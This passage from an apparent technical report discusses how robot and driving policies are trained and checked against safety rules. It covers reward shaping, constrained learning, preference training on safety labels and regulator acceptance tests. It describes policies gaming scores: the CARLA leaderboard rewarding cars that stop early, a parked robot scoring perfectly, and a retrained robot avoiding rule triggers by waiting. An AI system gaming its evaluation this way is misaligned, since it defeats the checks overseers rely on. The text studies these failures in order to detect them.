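Sakano and colleagues report an average gain of 43.8%, but the six gains average 39.5 points. The average rises to 43.8 if the gain for "No Sharp Turns" is entered as 53 points instead of 27. The caption for that rule gives 53%, which is the gain for the speed limit, so this is probably a copying error. The text also gives "Don't Linger" an original rate of 18%, which is the rate for "Timed Completion" in the tables. If the designers relied on that figure, they raised the obstacle penalty to improve a rate that was already higher than they thought.

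The two experiments are evidence that rule-by-rule feedback can help a Designer, but neither tests whether combining that feedback into a weighted score helps. Sakano and colleagues report no weights and no value of S for either policy. The designers used the findings for each rule, and where speed and lap time conflicted, the regulators used their judgement without stating how much of one they would trade for the other.

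For the TurtleBot3, even the effect of the new reward is uncertain. Sakano and colleagues trained the original policy for only 500 episodes and describe it as not well trained. They then trained it for a few hundred more episodes with the new reward, but didn't run a control in which the same policy got the same number of extra episodes with the old reward. The share of runs that reached the target in time tripled, although neither change to the reward was about reaching the target. Smoother driving may have helped, but a half-trained policy would probably have improved with more training under either reward.

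The evidence from the game is stronger, because the two largest gains were on rules whose penalties had changed. The smallest gain, on "Wait to Accelerate", could be due to chance. Violating runs fell from 13 to 5, which gives a p-value of about 0.08 on Fisher's exact test, and the rule's AVRV got worse.

Sakano and colleagues report much lower p-values for the other rules, down to 7 × 10⁻³⁸ for the track rule. These p-values show that the two sets of runs differ. But each set comes from a single trained policy, and training again with the same reward would produce a somewhat different policy. To measure how much of a gain comes from the reward, researchers would need to train several policies with each reward.

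"No Sharp Turns" also shows how a penalty can fail to match its rule. The rule limits how long the robot may keep turning fast, but the new penalty applies to changes in angular acceleration. A robot that drives in a steady, tight circle avoids the penalty almost entirely and still breaks the rule. After retraining, 64 of the 100 runs still broke the rule. A penalty for each step of fast turning beyond the 50th would have matched the rule more closely.

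Sakano and colleagues also ran both policies on a real TurtleBot3, in a 2.5 m square at half speed, with the target 1 m ahead and 1 m to the left. The original policy often failed to reach the target. The revised policy reached it but turned more often than in simulation. They claim a 27% improvement on the real robot but don't report how many runs they did or how many followed the rule. The figure also matches the 27-point gain on "No Sharp Turns" in simulation. The real-robot test is best read as a demonstration until they publish counts.

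### Robustness as a reward

A Designer can compute the reward from the rule's own formula instead of inventing a penalty that resembles the rule. Aksaray and colleagues explain why this is difficult. They use Q-learning, which learns the value of each action in each state. In their example, a robot at position 2 must get beyond position 3 before a deadline. With one step left, it should head straight there, but with plenty of time left, moving away first may do no harm. The best action therefore depends on the remaining time as well as the position. If the robot must also stay beyond position 3 for a while, the best action depends on its recent positions too.

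Another problem is that the robot does not get a reward after each action, because robustness is undefined until a run is long enough to cover all the time intervals in the formula.

Aksaray and colleagues deal with the history by redefining the state as the last τ positions, where τ depends on the time intervals in the formula. This can make the problem much larger, since 100 possible positions and τ = 3 give up to a million states. For many rules, a counter would be enough. For the track rule in the game, for example, the only history the policy needs is how long the car has been off the track.

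They also replace the objective with an approximation that provides a reward after every action. A standard approximation for the smallest of several margins m₁, m₂, … is

−(1/β) · ln(Σ exp(−β · mₜ))

where a larger β makes it more accurate. For the margins 0.3, 0.1, −0.2 and 0.2, the true minimum is −0.2. The formula gives −0.27 with β = 5 and −0.200 with β = 20. For a single run, maximising this expression is the same as maximising the sum of −exp(−β · mₜ), and that is an ordinary reward for each step.

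Increasing β reduces the possible error but widens the range of penalties. The error can be as large as ln(n)/β for n steps. In a run of 600 steps with β = 20, that is 0.32 m/s, which is more than the violation. With β = 200, the possible error falls to 0.03 m/s, but the penalty for one step at 1.7 m/s becomes e⁴⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁷, while the penalty for a step at 1.4 m/s is almost zero. Few learning algorithms would work with such a wide range.

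In 2017, Xiao Li, Cristian-Ioan Vasile and Calin Belta also used the robustness of a temporal logic formula as a reward, but computed it over a whole run. This avoids the approximation but gives only one reward value per run.

A reward based on robustness also gives credit for margin inside the limit and depends on units, as the raw measurement does. Using the normalised shortfall instead of the raw margin fixes both problems, but the reward then doesn't cover completing the delivery, so the Designer has to keep a separate term for that.

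### Shaping that leaves the goal unchanged

B touched a person in one run out of 100. If the reward penalises only contact, the policy receives that penalty about once in 60,000 steps, which gives it very little to learn from. A designer might add smaller penalties for approaching people, but these could change which behaviour gets the highest reward.

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to add guidance without this side effect. The Designer assigns every state a number Φ, its potential, and adds the following to the reward for moving from state s to state s′:

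γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the factor by which the algorithm discounts each later step. If γ = 1 and the potential is minus the distance to the destination in metres, moving one metre closer adds 1 to the reward and moving one metre back subtracts 1. Over a whole run, the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving the last one minus the first. If the potential is always set to zero at the end of a run, a robot that starts 10 m away gets exactly 10 extra points whatever it does. The addition therefore can't change which policy is best, or the order of any two policies with the same starting states.

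If the reward included a bonus for approaching the destination but no matching penalty for moving away, a robot could collect the bonus endlessly by driving back and forth.

Potential-based shaping can therefore help a policy learn sooner to avoid what the reward already penalises. For B, a potential that falls as the robot nears a person would provide feedback on every approach. But if the reward makes speeding worthwhile, speeding remains worthwhile after shaping. To add a missing safety requirement, a Designer has to change what counts as best, as the new speed penalty in the racing game did. When a retrained policy improves, it matters which kind of change the Designer made, because potential-based shaping can alter the result of a short training run, but its effect on the best policy disappears with enough training.

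In *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications*, Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2021) combine shaping with priorities. The Designer lists safety, target and comfort requirements with a partial order among them, and a program builds the shaping from the list. They report that policies learned faster than with other recent methods and drove more comfortably. They also report that two driving tasks transferred smoothly from simulation to F1TENTH cars, small-scale race cars for research.

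They also prove that the shaping doesn't change which policy is best, so the order of the requirements guides the learning but can't make safety outweigh speed if the underlying reward doesn't. A regulator told that a supplier trained with "safety first" in this sense should still ask what the underlying reward was.

### Limits instead of fixed weights

Every penalty described so far needs a size. If the penalty is too small, the robot keeps speeding because the extra reward for fast deliveries outweighs it. If it is too large, the robot may stay parked. Constrained reinforcement learning replaces the fixed size with a limit. The Designer sets how much violation is acceptable, and the algorithm searches for the policy with the highest reward within that limit.

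The usual method gives each limit a multiplier, λ, which starts low and changes during training. If R is the average reward, Cᵢ the average violation of rule i and bᵢ its limit, the policy learns to maximise

R − Σ λᵢ · (Cᵢ − bᵢ)

After each round of training, the algorithm updates the multipliers:

new λᵢ = max(0, old λᵢ + η · (Cᵢ − bᵢ))

η sets how fast the multipliers change. Suppose B's Designer limits the mean speed shortfall to 0.02, which is A's level, and sets η to 5. B starts at 0.12, so its multiplier rises by 0.5 in the first round and keeps rising while the shortfall is above the limit. If the shortfall later drops to 0.01, the multiplier falls by 0.05. Ideally it settles where speeding just stops being worthwhile. The multiplier is then an exchange rate between deliveries and speeding, but the algorithm found it, and it may be quite different for another robot.

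With a separate limit for each rule, the experts decide how much touching and how much fast cornering is tolerable, rather than how many fast corners are as bad as a touch. The robot then can't make up for touching people by cornering slowly. The experts could instead set one limit on the total weighted shortfall, which would keep the exchange rates they have already worked out and leave the algorithm with only one multiplier to find.

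SafeVLA, which Borong Zhang and co-authors published in 2025, was among the first methods to apply this approach to vision-language-action policies. (SafeVLA-Bench is a separate project by other researchers.) According to Fan and colleagues, SafeVLA trains in a purpose-built simulated environment, Safety-CHORES, and its safety signal is a cost that accumulates with violations. That signal exists only in Safety-CHORES, so nobody can yet use it to score recordings from other benchmarks.

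A later paper, *VLSA* (2025), criticises SafeVLA for offering no firm guarantee, because this kind of training treats safety as a soft objective and nothing enforces the limits while the robot is operating. It proposes a layer that constrains the robot's actions as it runs, without any retraining. The objection is fair, since the limit applies to an average. A policy with a limit of 0.03 on the share of runs with a touch may touch people in 3 runs out of 100, as F does. Setting the limit to zero doesn't solve this, because the multiplier then rises after every touch and never falls, which pushes the robot towards doing nothing.

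*ShieldVLA* (2026) likewise reports that such training often leaves violations or makes policies too cautious. Its method learns to estimate the region from which the robot can still stay safe. Inside the region, the policy learns only to do its task, and near the edge it learns only to get back, so it doesn't constantly trade reward against safety. The safety signal comes from a vision-language model that grades the scene against a written list of criteria. On five benchmarks, the cumulative safety cost was on average 57% lower than with SafeVLA, and the success rate was 0.13 higher. These comparisons, which the developers ran themselves, suggest that caution and task success conflict less than the results of multiplier methods imply.

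Another difficulty is that a policy has to commit violations to learn from them. *SafeDojo* (2026) tries to avoid this by training with a world model, a network that generates video of what would happen after an action. It predicts the safety cost from that video, so its predictions are only as accurate as the video.

### Training on pairs of runs

A Designer can also skip the reward and train the policy on pairs of runs, with the better run in each pair marked. The standard method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), adjusts the network to make the preferred output in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. People normally choose the preferred outputs, but a program that checks specifications can do so much more cheaply.

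#### Counting the rules that a plan satisfies

In an early example, *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback*, Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2023) asked the language model Llama 2 for step-by-step driving instructions, such as how to turn right at a traffic light, and converted each answer into a simple controller. A model checker, a program that searches all possible sequences of events, then tested each controller against 15 traffic rules. For each pair of answers to the same question, they marked the one that satisfied more rules as preferred. After they trained the model on about 3,000 such pairs, the share of rules satisfied rose from 60% to over 90%.

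The check found a fault that recorded runs might easily have missed. In one answer, the car looks for traffic from the left, then looks for pedestrians, then turns. If the light changes and traffic arrives while the car is looking for pedestrians, the car turns anyway. However, the check covers only events in a simplified, hand-built model of the road, and it assumes that the car carries out each action correctly.

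Counting broken rules gives every rule the same weight. Suppose the delivery robot touches a person in one run, and in another it reaches 2.5 m/s and turns at 2.0 rad/s. The run with the touch ranks higher by count, because it breaks one rule instead of two. With the experts' weights, the penalty is 0.6 for the touch and 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 for the other run, so the other run ranks higher. A Designer who wants to train on the experts' judgements can use the weighted scores to choose the preferred run in each pair. DPO uses only the order within each pair, so small errors in the weights rarely matter.

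The same count can guide changes to a language model's instructions instead of its network. In *LAD-VF*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2025) had one language model revise another's prompts according to which rules the second model's plans broke. On test tasks, the plans satisfied 86% of the 15 rules, or 95% if the prompt also included examples. The figure was 97.8% with DPO training and 1.3% when the prompt simply listed the rules.

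#### Training π0.5 on safety labels

Fan and colleagues applied DPO to robot movements. They used π0.5 on the ten LIBERO-Spatial tasks, in which a robot arm picks up a bowl from various places and puts it on a plate. The policy already succeeded almost every time, so it had nothing left to learn from success rates.

They divided the 50 standard starting states of each task into 20 for training, 20 for testing and 10 for validation. They ran the policy eight times from each training state, for a total of 1,600 runs. Of these runs, 1,577 succeeded, but 202 of the successful ones broke a safety rule, nearly always because the arm pushed another object more than 5 mm. They then paired safe and unsafe successes from the same starting state and got 607 pairs.

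The policy generates movements from random noise, and it is hard to calculate how likely it is to produce a given movement. Fan and colleagues instead measured L, the average error with which the policy reproduces a run's movements. For a safe run e⁺ and an unsafe run e⁻, the training minimises

log(1 + exp(200 · [(L(e⁺) − L₀(e⁺)) − (L(e⁻) − L₀(e⁻))])) + 20 · L(e⁺)

where L₀ is the error of a frozen copy of the original policy. The first part shrinks as the policy gets better at reproducing the safe run relative to the unsafe one. The last term keeps it close to the safe run, since otherwise it could lower the first part just by becoming bad at both, and worse at the unsafe one.

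Fan and colleagues compared this with several controls. Most of them copy selected runs, which means that the policy trains to reproduce them without seeing any rejected ones. Every policy then did the same 200 test runs:

| Training | Successful runs | Safe runs | Severity index |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original π0.5) | 99.5% | 85.0% | 0.107 |
| Copy random successes | 99.0% | 84.0% | 0.119 |
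| Copy random safe successes | 99.0% | 86.0% | 0.113 |
| Copy safe successes with the best margins | 98.5% | 86.5% | 0.091 |
| Copy safe successes, mostly from the two worst tasks | 99.5% | 88.0% | 0.091 |
| Good and bad labels from a return that includes severity | 99.5% | 84.0% | 0.151 |
| DPO, pairs drawn evenly | 98.5% | 87.5% | 0.080 |
| DPO, tasks drawn evenly, first training | 100.0% | 94.5% | 0.034 |
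| … second training | 97.0% | 89.5% | 0.065 |
| … third training | 99.0% | 88.5% | 0.080 |
| … mean of the three | 98.7% | 90.8% | 0.060 |

On average, DPO raised the share of safe runs from 85.0% to 90.8% and lowered the success rate by 0.8 percentage points. The drop in success rate was uneven. The policy from the second training failed in six of 200 runs, compared with one for the original policy.

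All three DPO trainings improved on the original policy, but their advantage over the best control is less certain. That control, which copied safe runs mostly from the two worst tasks, had 176 safe runs out of 200, while the three DPO policies had 189, 179 and 177. Without the first DPO policy, there is hardly any difference between DPO and the control. Each control was trained only once, so nobody knows how much its result would vary. Identical DPO trainings differed by up to six percentage points, which suggests that one training per method isn't enough to rank the methods.

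The control with good and bad labels comes closest to using a safety score as a reward. Each run got 1 point if it was successful and safe, minus its severity. Fan and colleagues labelled a run good if it did at least as well as the average of the eight runs from its starting state, added the label to the instruction during training, and asked for good runs in the test. Safety didn't improve, and the severity index got worse. However, the method reduced the score to a yes-or-no label, and the policy barely learned the difference between the two labels. Asking for bad runs changed the share of unsafe successes by only two percentage points. The result therefore shows that a sensible measure can fail as a training signal if the method uses it poorly, not that severity makes a poor reward.

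How the pairs were drawn may matter too. One task, picking up a bowl that stands on a small dish, supplied 37% of them. When every pair was equally likely to be drawn, unsafe successes on that task fell from 15 to 6 out of 20, but they rose from 1 to 5 on another task and from 9 to 11 on a third. When Fan and colleagues made every task equally likely to be drawn instead, all three policies improved on the two worst tasks. But the researchers also trained for twice as many steps and changed the make-up of each batch, so the balancing may not explain the improvement.

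On the same ten tasks, the original π0.5 was safe in 75.5% of runs in the main benchmark and in 85.0% here, with different starting states and a longer time limit. That difference is larger than the gain from retraining, which raised the rate from 85.0% to 90.8%. A Designer who compared the retrained policy's 90.8% with the published 75.5% would have reported a gain of 15 points instead of 6.

The experiment covers one policy and essentially one kind of violation, so it didn't need weights. Weights would matter only when the two runs in a pair break different rules. Fan and colleagues also used the same specifications for the training labels and the test, so the test doesn't show whether the policy became safer in ways those specifications don't measure.

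Training on pairs can only make a policy do more often what it already does sometimes. In one task, all the successful runs from three training states were unsafe, so these states supplied no pairs. The kitchen task in which every successful run of every policy broke a rule would supply none. The Designer would first have to get a safe run from somewhere else, such as a human demonstration, or ask the Regulator whether the rule suits the task.

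## Checking that a higher score means a safer policy

Training a policy on the Regulator's rules favours any behaviour that raises the score, whether or not it makes the robot safer. A delivery robot that never leaves its charging station breaks none of the three rules in the example and gets a perfect score of 1. Other ways of raising the score without improving safety are harder to spot, and each needs its own test.

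### Empty compliance

ROVER's "Don't Linger" rule requires a robot that comes close to an obstacle to move away soon. A robot that stands still in open space satisfies the rule because it never comes close to an obstacle. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction.

In the racing game, a car that stayed on the starting line would meet all three of ROVER's rules because it would never speed, leave the track or turn sharply. It would fail only the lap-time rule that Sakano and colleagues used in *SAFE-SMART*.

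Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, give a test for single runs. From each if-then rule, a program builds a second formula, which states that the "if" part never happens. For the rule that limits speed to 0.8 m/s within 1 m of a person, the second formula is

G[0,T] (p ≥ 1)

A run that meets the rule only because nobody comes within 1 m doesn't show how the policy behaves when somebody does. The second formula must cover exactly the period in which the rule applies. If a rule covers only the first minute, a person who approaches in the third minute doesn't count. An "always" rule such as "stay 0.5 m from people" has no "if" part, but the Regulator can choose a condition that tests it, such as a person within 2 m.

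A second violation rate divides violations by the number of runs that triggered the rule, instead of by all runs. *SafeManip* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms in simulated kitchens, reports violations per triggered event, because a policy that meets more dangerous situations can have more violations even if it handles each situation as well as another policy does. It also reports coverage, the share of the safety requirements triggered in reference demonstrations that the policy's run also triggers. An arm that stalls before it lifts a cup can't break any rule about carrying cups, but the stall shows up as low coverage.

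Empty compliance occurs in trained policies. In one test environment in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026), policies avoided the event that triggers a maintenance rule, whichever of the compared rewards they had trained on. Empty compliance seems to be rare in SafeVLA-Bench. Fan and colleagues looked for runs in which the robot never touched anything. They found none in 70 of 81 combinations of policy and task group, and in the others these runs made up at most 7.2% of the total. Leaving them out changed each safety rate by at most 3.8 percentage points.

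A policy's trigger count is sometimes low because the policy is safer. For example, a robot that takes an empty corridor to avoid people is safer than one that squeezes past them. A task-completion rule can rank this robot above one that stays parked, but only if completion has enough weight. If completion gets 5% of the total weight, a parked robot scores 0.95, while Policy B scores 0.941 even if it makes every delivery. Requiring a minimum completion rate rules out the parked robot.

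A rule can also be empty because of its wording. Dokhanchi and colleagues asked people who knew temporal logic to formalise the requirement that a car's speed goes over 100 at some time in the first 30 seconds and stays there for 20 seconds. One of them wrote

F[0,30] (if v > 100 then G[0,20] (v > 100))

Every possible run satisfies this formula. If the speed is 100 or less at any moment in the first 30 seconds, the "if" part is false at that moment, which is enough to satisfy "eventually". Otherwise, the speed stays above 100 for more than 20 seconds from the start, which also satisfies the formula. A Regulator can catch such mistakes by checking each rule on a made-up run that should fail it.

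### A score that rose when the car stopped

CARLA is a driving simulator with a public leaderboard for self-driving programs. The leaderboard's driving score for a route is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, the factor started at 1, and each infraction multiplied it by a fixed number, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light.

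Suppose a car on a 10 km route hits another vehicle just after the 2, 4, 6 and 8 km marks. (The route is invented.) If the car stops for good at one of these marks or finishes the route, its scores are:

| Car stops at | Collisions | Score, version 2.0 | Score, version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 km | 1 | 40 × 0.6 = 24 | 40 / 1.7 = 23.5 |
| 6 km | 2 | 60 × 0.6² = 21.6 | 60 / 2.4 = 25 |
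| 8 km | 3 | 80 × 0.6³ = 17.3 | 80 / 3.1 = 25.8 |
| 10 km (finish) | 4 | 100 × 0.6⁴ = 13 | 100 / 3.8 = 26.3 |

Under version 2.0, the car scores almost twice as many points by stopping at 4 km as by finishing. Each 2 km adds 20 percentage points of completion, but each collision removes 40% of the score so far.

Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, worked out the best place to stop. If infractions multiply the factor by I per kilometre on average, the expected score after d kilometres of a route of length L is

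100 · (d / L) · Iᵈ

This is highest at d = −1/ln(I), whatever the length of the route. Zimmerlin and colleagues estimated I at 0.43 for their own driving program, which gives 1.18 km on a route of 10.3 km. When they made the car stop after 1.5 km, its average score on the official validation routes rose from 0.96 to 5.10, although the driving itself had not improved and the share of the route it completed fell from 69% to 11%. None of the good leaderboard entries completed more than about 18% of the test routes, so they conclude that all of those entries stopped early in some form, deliberately or not.

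They proposed a penalty based on infractions per kilometre, so that driving further in the same manner would no longer shrink the factor. CARLA acknowledged the problem but chose a different formula for version 2.1, introduced in March 2025:

penalty factor = 1 / (1 + Σ cⱼ · nⱼ)

Here nⱼ is the number of infractions of type j, and CARLA sets cⱼ to 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for hitting a vehicle and 0.4 for running a red light. The last column of the table uses this formula. With this formula, if infractions occur at a steady rate, driving farther always raises the score.

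A car can still score higher by stopping early if the danger lies near the end of the route. A car that stops after 90% of the route without an infraction scores 90, and one that finishes but hits a pedestrian scores 50. Stopping is safer for a car that can't handle the last junction, but the score then no longer shows whether the car can drive the route.

To check whether a policy can raise a score by stopping early, the Regulator can cut the recorded runs off at various points and see whether the average score rises. For the weighted safety score, cutting a run short can never worsen the result for an "always" rule, because the worst value in part of a run can't be worse than the worst value in the whole run. This is another reason to require a minimum completion rate.

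### A rule that got worse

When Policy F replaces Policy B, the score rises from 0.938 to 0.982, but the number of runs in which the robot touches a person also rises, from 1 to 3. The Regulator therefore also has to compare the policies rule by rule.

A simple check flags a rule if its violation rate has risen by more than chance would explain. With n runs of each version, the standard error of the difference between the two rates is

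SE = √(p_old · (1 − p_old) / n + p_new · (1 − p_new) / n)

and the check flags the rule if p_new − p_old is more than 1.645 · SE. For B and F, the rise is 0.02 and the threshold is 0.032, so the check finds nothing wrong. It would miss most harmful changes in rare events, and a Designer who sent fewer runs would pass even more easily.

A stricter check makes the Designer show that the rule did not get much worse. For each rule, the Regulator decides beforehand how large a rise is tolerable, and the policy passes only if

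(p_new − p_old) + 1.645 · SE

is below that margin. For F the result is 0.052, so the recordings are compatible with about five extra touches per 100 deliveries. Under this check, too few runs lead to a failure instead of a pass. Checking many rules doesn't weaken it either. Since the policy has to pass on every rule, the chance of accepting one that is worse by the full margin on some rule stays at about 5%. (The formula is an approximation, and for very rare events an exact method is better.)

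Averages over tasks can hide losses in the same way. In Fan and colleagues' retraining experiment, the policy that copied safe runs mostly from the two worst tasks had fewer unsafe successes overall, 23 instead of 29 in 200 runs. On one of those two tasks, unsafe successes fell from 15 to 8 out of 20, but on the other they rose from 9 to 11. With 20 runs per task, a rise of 2 could easily be chance. Even a rise from 1 to 5 would have a p-value of 0.18 on Fisher's exact test. A regulator who wants to check each task separately needs far more runs per task.

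### Hazards that no rule names

The score covers only the listed rules. The Regulator can withhold some rules from the Designer to test whether training has made the robot safer in general or has only fitted it to the list. If scores improve on the published rules and get worse on the withheld ones, training has probably reduced one hazard while increasing another.

Checking a withheld rule is quick if the recordings contain the right signals. Fan and colleagues tried this with a limit on twisting force at any contact, meant to catch a robot that pries at a drawer or wedges its gripper under something. Their recordings already contained the signal, so rescoring 600 old runs took 1.3 seconds. Three policies broke the new rule in 4.0 to 6.5% of runs, and the existing rules had not flagged most of those runs. They still left the rule out of their score because they had no good justification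 for the limit. To be able to check withheld rules, the Regulator should ask for more signals than the published rules need.

It's hard to blame a Designer for breaking a secret requirement, so a withheld rule is fairer if it measures a published hazard in another way. For example, if the published rule measures distance from people, the withheld rule could measure contact force. A withheld rule stops being secret once the Regulator reports a failure on it, so the Regulator needs a supply of new ones.

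### Situations that no run contains

All 100 runs of the racing game used one circuit under the same conditions, so we can't tell from them whether the car would obey the rules on a different track. Zimmerlin and colleagues tested their program in a simulated town after training it with and without data from that town. With early stopping, it scored 5.10 with the data and 3.73 without. This difference is in the expected direction but isn't conclusive, because they also report that identical programs' scores differed by more than 1 point across repeated leaderboard submissions.

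Tests on withheld starting conditions are unlikely to reveal very rare hazards. A hazard that occurs in one delivery in 2,000 has about a 5% chance of appearing in 100 runs. With a simulator, the Regulator can search for such hazards. A program picks starting conditions, simulates a run and computes its robustness. It then tries conditions similar to those that gave low robustness, and stops when robustness turns negative or time runs out. Dokhanchi and colleagues recommend also checking these runs for empty compliance, because a search that finds no failure means little if most of its runs never triggered the rule.

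Failures that a search finds don't belong in the score's averages, because the search selected them for being bad. They are more useful as a separate list of test cases that the Regulator can rerun on every later version of the policy.

ROVER's division of roles makes both methods difficult. A Designer who records the runs has to know the starting conditions. The Regulator can keep those conditions secret, or search, only if it has a copy of the policy it can run itself, but it doesn't need to see inside the network.

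### From simulation to hardware

Fan and colleagues also tested SmolVLA, one of the policies from their simulated benchmark, on a real robot, a low-cost arm called the SO-101. They trained it on 200 demonstrations with the arm. In each of four tasks, it then tried 10 times to put an object into a box. The objects were a packet of jello, a box of butter, a fruit punch and a blue can. The policy succeeded in 26 of 40 runs. In 4 of those 26 (15%, with a 95% interval of about 6 to 34%), the object slipped or fell too early but still landed in the box.

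They could score only two of the eight kinds of rule. The arm has no force or torque sensors, so one of the researchers judged from video whether the held object slipped and whether other objects moved. On a well-equipped robot, Fan and colleagues expect three of the nine signals behind the eight kinds of rule to be available directly and five to need calibration. The ninth, the movement of other objects, requires external cameras or similar equipment. A score from hardware may therefore cover fewer rules than a score from simulation, and comparing the two totals would be misleading.

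In simulation, none of the 18 policies on the tabletop tasks broke the slip rule, but on the real arm the object slipped or fell in 6 of the 28 runs in which the robot lifted it. The two tests used different arms, objects and criteria for slipping (2 cm of downward movement in simulation, any visible slip on video for the real arm), so the gap doesn't measure the simulator's error. But a Regulator who had dropped the slip rule because no policy broke it in simulation would have missed the main problem on the real arm.

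### A worked acceptance check

This example and its numbers are invented. The Designer retrains Policy B and submits the result as Policy G. The Regulator runs both from the same 1,000 starting conditions, which the Designer has not seen. It has decided in advance that the score must rise, that G may not touch anyone, and how much each rate may worsen:

| | Policy B | Policy G | Upper limit on the rise | Allowed rise |
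|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that break the distance rule | 10 | 10 | 0.7 points | 1 point |
| Runs that break the speed rule | 300 | 50 | below zero | 2 points |
| Runs that break the turning rule | 500 | 100 | below zero | 2 points |
| Runs that break a withheld rule on hard braking | 60 | 58 | 1.5 points | 2 points |
| Deliveries not completed | 30 | 45 | 2.9 points | 3 points |

B makes contact in all ten of its distance violations, while G passes at 0.25 m in its violations. The speeding and turning violations exceed their limits by as much as before. The score rises from 0.938 to 0.987, and the 95% interval for the gain is 0.044 to 0.054. G meets every requirement so far.

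The Regulator then counts the runs that tested the distance rule. B came within 2 m of a person in 400 runs and G in only 100. G therefore broke the rule in 10% of the runs in which it met somebody, compared with 2.5% for B (p ≈ 0.002). The recordings show that G met so few people because it waits at the loading bay until the corridor is empty. The time limit for deliveries is long enough to allow this.

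Waiting is sensible, but it won't work in a building where the corridor is never empty, so the Regulator runs G another 300 times with a steady stream of people. G meets somebody in 290 of these runs, breaks the distance rule in 29 and touches a person in 2. It fails the no-contact requirement, so the Regulator rejects it and sends the Designer recordings of the 29 runs that broke the distance rule. Because the recordings reveal the starting conditions of those runs, the Regulator replaces those conditions before the next version arrives.
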